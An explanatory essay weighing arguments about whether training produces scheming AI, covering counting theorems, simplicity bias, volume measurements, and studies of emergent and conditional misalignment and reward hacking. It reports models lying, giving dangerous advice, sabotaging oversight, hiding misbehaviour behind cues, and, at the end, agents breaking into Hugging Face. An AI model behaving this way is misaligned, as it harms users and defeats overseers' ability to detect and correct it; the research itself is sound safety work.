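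Hubinger agrees with Belrose and Pope that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count solutions in it effectively. They mainly disagree about what to believe until somebody does. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't justify a figure that low, because rebutting an argument for expecting schemers is not evidence against them. To support their estimate, they need strong evidence that training actively disfavours schemers.

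### A theorem about random rewards

In 2021 Turner and others proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and later settle in one of three rooms, and the four outcomes have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the best policy is to stay on. The same is true for any four different rewards. The theorem extends this symmetry argument to environments in which one choice leads to at least as many options as another, with the options arranged in the same way.

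The measure here treats every way of assigning rewards to outcomes as equally likely, but developers don't choose rewards that way. A developer who wants a robot that accepts being switched off will reward it for accepting, so her reward will be one of the other six, which rank being switched off first. The result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the robot could be switched off in any of five places and we counted each as a separate outcome, being switched off would be optimal for five-eighths of the orders.

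The theorem is also about optimal policies, and a trained network may not follow the optimal policy for any simple reward. The theorem does identify a real risk for a developer who builds a very capable planner and gives it a goal without considering shutdown, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such a planner. Turner now regards the theorem as an irrelevant counting argument.

### Theorems about rare safe models

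Yao offers several proofs that safe models are too rare to find. One concerns systems that can compute any yes-or-no function of m bits. There are 2 to the power of 2ᵐ such functions. If exactly one is safe, that is one in 65,536 functions for four bits and about one in 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives every function the same weight. Yao's own example of a safe function is one that always outputs 0. For the small network with seven inputs, his formula gives a share of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Suppose the 40 neurons in that network's last hidden layer are ReLU neurons, whose signals are never negative, and the network outputs 1 only if their weighted sum plus a constant is positive. The network then outputs 0 for every input whenever all 40 weights and the constant are negative. If each sign is random, this happens with a probability of 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.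 Even before training, and without including other settings that compute the same function, that is about 10²⁶ times as often as Yao's count implies.

Another of Yao's theorems concerns the weights directly. It states that the weight settings of a ReLU network that are robustly safe, meaning safe even after small changes to the input, have a total volume of zero. A simple network contradicts this. Let

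f(x) = b + w × max(0, x)

for inputs x between 0 and 1, and call an output of 1 or more unsafe. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8, and it stays below 1 even if something shifts the input by almost 0.5. These settings form a square with an area of 0.16, which isn't zero.

A network that exceeds the safety margin stays safe after a small enough change to its weights, as every setting inside the square does. Yao claims in the proof that a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe, but this can be true only of a network that barely meets the margin.

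Yao's own experiment also fits badly with a volume of zero. He drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. Random draws would almost never hit a set whose volume was zero, yet he presents this result as support for the theorem. At that rate, a developer who could recognise a safe policy would find one after about 270 draws on average, without any training.

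Yao also argues that if the safe settings form a thin enough set, a typical training path will never meet it. That would be true if the path were unrelated to the set's location, but training moves the weights towards a lower loss, like a marble rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. The lowest point has no volume and a random path would miss it, but the marble ends up there or very close to it. So even if perfectly safe settings were rare, training could still reach them or come very close if lowering the loss led towards them. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao argues that training for capability generally works against safety, but he supports this with a short informal sketch about smooth patterns and sharp exceptions, not with measurements.

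A related theorem uses Bayesian reasoning to show that if the safe settings start with a probability of zero, no finite amount of data can raise it. This is correct, but starting at zero assumes the result the theorem is supposed to support, because evidence can raise a positive starting probability, however small.

### Can a universal approximator be safe?

A universal approximator is a family of networks that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough neurons. Yao (2025) argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that any useful network of this kind must be full of "catastrophes", points where a small change in the input causes a large change in behaviour. According to Yao, almost all smooth functions are dense with such points, so a randomly chosen large network almost certainly is too.

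The family as a whole can approximate every function, but each member is only one function. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on an interval, including very erratic ones, but 2x + 1 is a polynomial and its output changes by exactly twice the change in x. Training gives the developer one member of the family. To know whether it is erratic, she has to know which members training tends to produce.

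Yao's count of catastrophes in ReLU networks is also far too high, because he includes every place where a neuron switches on or off. At these places, the slope of the neuron's output changes, but the output doesn't jump. He calculates that in a network with 100 neurons and two inputs, over 40% of the input space lies dangerously close to such a place.

Yao uses a formula for large networks, based on randomly placed boundaries, to derive a maximum safe complexity of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, on a scale where GPT-4 has a complexity of 10¹². By this standard, a network with a single parameter is tens of thousands of times too complex. But the output of the one-parameter function f(x) = x/2 always changes by half as much as its input.

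Yao does have evidence that trained networks can be fragile. Researchers have found adversarial examples for many kinds of network. These are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a badly wrong answer. They are a good reason not to rely on a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs when an attacker can choose the input. But this evidence comes from networks that people have trained and tested, and it does not depend on the count of random functions. Yao accepts that training is biased towards stable regions of the weights, at least on inputs like the training data, and a count of all possible networks leaves out this bias.

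## Which solutions does training favour?

Nobody knows how likely a language model's training is to reach each solution. We can calculate these probabilities exactly for a network with two weights, and researchers have measured them in somewhat larger networks.

### Two weights, four functions

Take a network with one input x, which is either 0 or 1, whose output is the sign of wx + b. Draw w and b independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The output is the sign of b when x = 0 and the sign of w + b when x = 1, so four functions are possible:

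| Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | 3/8 |
| − | − | 3/8 |
| + | − | 1/8 |
| − | + | 1/8 |

These numbers follow from treating each pair (w, b) as a point in a plane. The distribution looks the same in every direction, so a function's probability is the share of the full circle that its region takes up. The lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 cross at 45° and divide the plane into two wedges of 135° and two of 45°. Each 135° wedge has probability 135/360 = 3/8. The constant functions correspond to the wider wedges because b contributes to both outputs.

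Now suppose we learn that the output at x = 0 is +. Two functions still fit. If we count functions, as the principle of indifference would suggest, the output at x = 1 has a 1/2 chance of matching. If we draw weights at random until they fit, the chance is

(3/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4.

Ordinary training by gradient descent can strengthen this preference. At x = 0 the output depends only on b, so training on that example increases b and doesn't change w. If training stops when b = 2, the output at x = 1 is negative only if w is below −2, which has a probability of about 2.3%, so the outputs match about 98% of the time. Here the architecture and the training method favour the same function, and much of the research on larger networks is about how much each contributes.

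### Random networks with seven inputs

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, made the same kind of measurement on networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions each network computed. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that many file-compression programs use. A row of 128 zeros compresses very well, and a row of coin tosses hardly at all. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

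P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so a network with random weights is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. Picking a function at random instead would almost always give a very complex one.

A slightly weaker bias would upset this balance. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the total for all functions of complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 100 would then be 256 times as likely, taken together, as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in a similar way by drawing the weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. This puts their networks in a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Even there, they estimate that the simplest functions are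 about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this is not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks that started in the chaotic regime made far more errors and typically learned something more complex than the target. The others typically learned something simpler than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the 64 examples did no better than guessing.

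Mingard and colleagues varied the bias itself, so their results are better evidence that simplicity bias causes good generalisation than a correlation would be. The results are also relevant to Goodman's riddle. Which functions look simple depends on how the 128 outputs are ordered, but the usual order predicts which functions random networks compute, so which vocabulary suits these networks is a matter of fact.

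Larger networks seem to behave similarly. Mingard and colleagues found that networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs also generalised worse when pushed towards chaos. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite evidence of a simplicity bias in untrained language models. But Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that training adds.

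### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) questioned whether good generalisation requires gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise well because well-generalising solutions fill most of the low-loss region of weight space. One way to test this is "guess and check", drawing weights at random until a network gets every training example right. They found that, with very few training examples, methods without gradients reached a test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

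Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to unsuitable starting weights. They gave small image networks 16 pictures of handwritten zeros and sevens and produced 2,000 networks with each method. Guess and check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new pictures. Gradient descent averaged 83.6% when it started from the same large weights Chiang and colleagues used, but 96.3% from a standard starting distribution. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every training picture is on the right side of the boundary, and training almost stops. From smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary further from the examples, much as pushing b up to 2 does in the two-weight network. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because scaling a layer of these networks by a positive number doesn't change which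 answer scores higher.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no errors on the training pictures, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions that generalise best therefore occupy only a small part of the region that fits the data, at least with so few examples. The architecture still accounts for much of the accuracy. Guess and check does not favour solutions that generalise, yet its networks classified 82.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

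### Larger training sets

Guess and check soon requires too much computation. If a network's answers were coin tosses, it would fit 16 binary labels about once in 65,536 draws and 32 labels about once in four billion. Studying more data requires another way to estimate the volumes. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, did this for a small network that learned to classify points arranged in spirals. Among the settings with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy occupied the most volume. In 2026, Yang and others reported similar results for many other tasks with larger training sets, although in one of their examples the advantage vanished when the network was wide enough.

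In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative results came from experiments with at most 32 training examples and the positive ones from experiments with many more, so they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had roughly 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

Their method comes from physics, where it serves to count the states of a material at each energy. It estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. A program starts from one setting and repeatedly proposes to flip a few weights. It accepts the change with probability

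min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

where A′ and Q′ are the new scores. If one pair of scores has 1,000 times as many settings as another, the program always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one, but accepts only one in 1,000 moves back. With the right values of g it would visit every pair equally often. It doesn't know them at first, so it raises its estimate for a pair at every visit and makes smaller adjustments as the visits even out. The longest run took 645 hours.

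Among the settings that fit all the training images, the most common value of Q is the test score that guess and check would almost certainly reach. These results are for the basic network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Both have ten categories.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Errors of random sampling ÷ errors of gradient descent |
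|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap in accuracy does shrink, falling on MNIST from about 30 percentage points to 13.5, but such gaps tend to narrow as both methods improve because accuracy can't rise above 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage grew on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the advantage shrank by either measure. The results support the view that architecture accounts for more of a network's generalization when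 there is more data, but they are too mixed to show that the advantage of gradient descent would disappear in a large model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical study, calls the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

Pakman and colleagues also explain why a network can learn from few examples even though it could compute an astronomical number of functions. If a random setting computes the target function with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p draws on average, so it behaves as if there were only about 1/p candidates. In the formula for how many examples are enough, ln(1/p) then replaces the logarithm of the number of all possible functions. Suppose p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives roughly

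(230 + 3) / 0.01 ≈ 23,000 examples,

however many other functions the network could have computed.

### The room around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of the neighbourhood around a trained network's weights in which its outputs stay nearly the same. The neighbourhood contains every point that can be reached by moving in a straight line from those weights until the average KL divergence from the original outputs reaches 0.01. Its size, called the local volume, is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it.

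For n weights, the ordinary volume of such a region is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction. This average is very hard to estimate. In a model with 31 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away contributes about 10^134,000 times as much, so a few directions account for nearly all of the average, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use information that the training program has already collected to sample flat directions more often, then correct for the oversampling. The method rarely overestimates the volume by much, so when two versions of it disagree, they trust the larger estimate. They don't know how close even that estimate is to the true volume.

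For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which is 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so this figure doesn't mean that training was lucky. The volume hypothesis depends only on the ratios between such probabilities.

The figure also corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight exactly takes only 32 bits, so this can't be the shortest description of the model. Either the estimate of the volume is too low or the starting distribution is a poor code for trained weights.

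Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for failing on a separate set of pictures. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on training pictures, where the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Local volume tends to shrink as any network learns more, so a small volume can reflect knowledge as well as bad generalisation.

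A strong form of the volume hypothesis holds that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a given parameter setting depends only on its starting probability and its loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training samples this way between whole basins, the regions from which it flows to the same low-loss area, but not within them.

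### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, studies how the volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. Let V(c) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ,

and λ is the learning coefficient. With one weight w and a loss of w², the permitted settings run from −√c to √c, so V(c) = 2√c and λ = 1/2. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², they form a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)² instead, only the sum matters. The permitted settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, and λ is 1/2 again although there are two weights. The learning coefficient is therefore a measure of complexity that doesn't count redundant weights.

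A Bayesian learner with n examples gives a region a total weight of roughly

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the region's average loss per example above the best possible. Suppose an exact rule has λ = 50 and L = 0, while a cruder one has λ = 20 and L = 0.01. The cruder rule has more weight as long as 0.01n is less than 30 ln n, which is true up to about 31,000 examples. After that the exact rule takes over.

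*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues that broad basins are only part of the explanation for generalisation. Two basins can be equally large at one loss threshold and very different in size at a stricter one. A basin's measured size also depends on whether its boundary is set by a change in behaviour or a change in loss. Scherlis and Belrose measured behaviour and found that the volume shrank at the fastest possible rate as the threshold tightened, as if no weight were redundant. Earlier studies that measured loss found slower rates. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from their stricter definition of a neighbourhood or from the distribution they used for the weights.

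### Small weights and short programs

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between small weights and short programs. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum. As functions become more complex, the smallest sum of squared weights that can compute a function f satisfies

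(smallest sum of squares) / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

The proof works in both directions. A network with few non-zero weights can be described by a short list of their positions and values, and a program of fixed length can run the network from that list. Conversely, a short program fits into a network with few non-zero weights, because each weight's position in a large table carries information. By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights, at about 20 bits each.

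So if training with well-chosen weight decay reached the best possible solution, it would compress the data almost as well as the shortest description could. The theorem does not imply that training reaches this solution, and no training method always can, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every function. The result also does not carry over easily to random weights. Musat shows that if the weights of looped networks are independent random draws, then as the networks grow, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none ever produce an output. Mingard and colleagues, in contrast, measured ordinary networks of fixed depth.

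### What test accuracy leaves out

These studies all measure how well a network does on new examples of the same kind as its training data. That doesn't measure alignment, because a model that waits for power before it misbehaves would also do well on those examples. Pakman and colleagues point out that "generalising well" isn't a property of a training set, because it depends on the inputs the network gets later and what counts as the right answer for them.

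Networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in ways that appear only when they learn new data. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two groups of networks that had learned modular arithmetic, one produced by ordinary training and the other by sampling the most common kind of solution. After both groups had memorised some noisy new data, the sampled networks were still about 95% accurate on the original task, while the ordinarily trained networks had fallen to about 75%.

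*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them. It also argues that such a solution can pass tests on held-out data but fail in deployment.

In the two-weight network, the same bias can help or harm. Suppose x = 0 is an ordinary request, x = 1 is a dangerous one, + means that the model complies, and training covers only x = 0. Random sampling then gives the intended function a probability of 3/4 if the designers want the model to comply with both requests, but 1/4 if they want it to refuse the dangerous one. A simplicity bias makes an arbitrary exception such as "lie after midnight on a certain date" less likely, but it also makes exceptions that people want less likely, unless training includes examples of them.

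More data does not help if it is all of the same kind. In the example with the two learning coefficients, training favoured the exact rule because the cruder one had a higher loss. If the two rules agree on every training example, L is 0 for both, and the cruder rule's advantage grows as n increases.

### Are aligned goals simpler?

People who think misaligned goals are simpler usually argue that human values are complicated. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify human values and 1,000 bits to define a paperclip. If each extra bit halves the probability, a network that had to build its goal from nothing would be 2^999,000 times as likely to end up with the goal of making paperclips as with human values.

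But a language model learns a great deal about what people want before anyone trains it to act as an assistant, because it has to predict what they write. The comparison should therefore count only the extra bits that each goal needs beyond what the network already stores. If the model has concepts for both "what the user wants" and "paperclips", specifying either one as the goal may take about the same number of bits, which would remove the 999,000-bit difference. This reply is weaker for a system that learns its goals and its knowledge together by trial and error, since the system may settle on a crude goal before it has a concept of the intended one. The reply also assumes that the model's concept of what users want is accurate enough to remain a good target when a capable system pursues it.

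The most worrying rival to a truthful assistant is a model that follows the rule "give the answer that the markers would believe", rather than one that pursues paperclips. Either this rule or "tell the truth" could be the shorter one. Following the rule about belief requires a detailed picture of the markers, which the model may already have from predicting human text. Telling the truth requires the model to translate its information into words that people understand correctly, even on subjects where its concepts differ from theirs.

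Mistakes in the training data can matter more than this difference in length. Suppose the truthful rule is 1,000 bits shorter than its rival, so that a Bayesian learner starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the truthful rule. Whenever the markers reward a believable falsehood, the truthful rule gives that answer a probability of, say, 1%, and the rival gives it nearly 100%. Each such label multiplies the odds by about 100 in the rival's favour, so about 150 of them cancel the advantage. Developers can reduce this effect by correcting labels and adding questions on which the two rules disagree, but they have much less control over which rule is simpler.

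How much a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it depends on which kind of simplicity training favours. In a looped network, only the length of the program counts, not its running time. For a common type of network without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that links how small the weights can be to the size of a circuit, in which every step needs its own parts. A step that runs 1,000 times needs one instruction in a program but 1,000 copies in a circuit. Extra reasoning should therefore be a greater handicap for a schemer that answers at once than for one that writes out its reasoning first, because a model that writes can reuse its layers for each new word.

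Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of local volume will help detect scheming. They haven't tested this, and their poisoned network was an easier case because they had a normal network to compare it with. An auditor who finds that a language model has a small local volume would need to know whether the model is scheming or has just learned more.

Some experiments suggest that an unwanted rule can be simpler than the intended one. One example is the model that learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. Another may be emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

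## How have trained language models generalised beyond their alignment training?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the earliest direct tests of which rule training selects when several fit. The researchers trained a network on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "move right" and "go to the wall" all earned the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, the network still played skilfully but ran to the right instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

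Their training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same training.

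Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more variety improved it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. Variety worked less easily in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around an area near the corner, but the network kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

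### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned language models, training finished models further on a small set of requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security holes and no warning about them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

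Betley and others also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed aligned. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and this didn't cause broad misalignment either. So the insecure code alone was not enough, and what the answer implies about an assistant that would give it also seems to matter.

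Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, whereas training it on correct answers did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

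Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer to imitate, they take this result as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

They also report that Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others found the effect in much smaller models. One with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. According to the study *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), the effect holds across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

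### The broad rule and the narrow one

At least two rules fit the examples of insecure code: "write insecure code but otherwise behave well" and "behave maliciously". In 2026 Soligo, Turner and others compared the two solutions directly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that general misalignment was much easier to reach than the narrow kind, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights gives a low loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are disturbed.

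This comparison comes closest so far to measuring what the counting arguments try to estimate, because it tests how easily training reaches each of two solutions that fit the same data. Stability is also related to local volume, since a solution that survives larger disturbances has a larger region of similar solutions around it. But the comparison covers only two kinds of solution and starts from an already trained model, so it can't establish how often training from random weights would produce a schemer.

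Zhang and colleagues looked for other solutions by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This is weaker evidence because changing the schedule is only one way to search for other solutions.

A Bayesian calculation shows how narrow examples could select a broad rule. Suppose a model starts with these odds between behaving well everywhere, behaving maliciously everywhere, and behaving maliciously only around code:

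1 : 10⁻⁶ : 10⁻⁹.

The last rule is a thousand times less likely than the second because it needs about ten extra bits to specify when it applies. Suppose that each insecure answer is ten times as likely under either malicious rule as under the good one. After 12 examples the odds are

1 : 10⁶ : 10³.

After training only on examples about code, the model behaves maliciously everywhere. If a teacher asks for insecure code, a good assistant and a malicious one would both write it, so those examples don't change the odds that the assistant is malicious. This matches the result for legitimate requests. Real training is not exactly Bayesian, and the numbers are only illustrative.

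The same tendency to learn broad rules can help developers. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the one remaining case was ambiguous. Training on correct but unrelated health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Good behaviour therefore spread between fields about as readily as bad behaviour had. Some other misbehaviour they tested for declined but didn't return to its original level.

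Good behaviour may not be the default. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general malice, but it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people. Even the answers readers rated highest caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones.

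Early training on good examples doesn't seem to protect a model against later bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI. The one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems started with a much lower rate of misalignment, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

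### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to "personas", characters that a model learns to imitate from its training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other bad behaviour. The team found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

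Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its activity on the training examples. The model's answers to closer prompts tended to become more harmful after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. This figure somewhat overstates how predictable the spread is, because it describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best correlation.

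Models that Li and colleagues simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Their correlations averaged close to zero but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The comparison is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning just activates a general evil character, but it doesn't rule out a role for personas.

The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that expressed the same false claims, and format changes like this reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction of activity associated with misalignment. Removing the direction found in that model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. A developer who wants to undo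 emergent misalignment this way may therefore need to know which data caused it.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Suppose the developer in the Bayesian example tries to repair her model with ordinary conversations, each ten times less likely under the rule "behave maliciously everywhere" than under the other two. After six of them, the odds have gone from 1 : 10⁶ : 10³ to

1 : 1 : 10³.

The model now behaves well in conversation and maliciously around code. Training it on more ordinary conversations can't correct this, because a model that always behaves well would give the same answers in them.

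Dubiński and colleagues found something very similar in real models and called it conditional misalignment. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. In some tests they added a "coding prompt", an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt, for mixtures with up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
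|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. With a cue present, the misbehaviour was as broad as in the original experiment and not limited to code or recipes.

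Training on helpful conversations worked better when it came after the bad training. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41% of its answers with the coding prompt were misaligned. The Bayesian example would predict a much higher rate with the prompt, so ordinary conversations evidently weaken the rule about code to some extent.

These results make the difference between "truthful" and "truthful until some condition is met" less hypothetical. Training produced these conditional rules from ordinary mixtures of data, without anyone designing them. A tester could collect any number of clean answers to ordinary questions without learning how the model answers them with a coding prompt, and she is unlikely to guess the cue if she doesn't know what the bad examples looked like. But the conditions were much simpler than "until I gain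 power", and Dubiński and colleagues found no sign that the models were waiting for an opportunity.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but they may accidentally reward cheating. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes an automatic test without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in a realistic training setup became misaligned in other ways too. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training, the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

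Reward hacking doesn't always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, and it showed no misalignment (0%) on their main test, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes only that cheating develops into wider misalignment "in some cases".

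One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. Cheating is then no longer evidence that the assistant is dishonest, just as writing insecure code isn't when a teacher asks for it. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's study, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

However, the instruction can become a cue for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without any instruction, the model behaved much better than one trained in the usual way. But it gave misaligned answers when instructed to be direct and honest, an instruction that had no such effect on the original model. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, weakened these cues but did not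 remove them. Both methods are closer to what Anthropic did, which may partly explain its better result.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Cheating led to real harm in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

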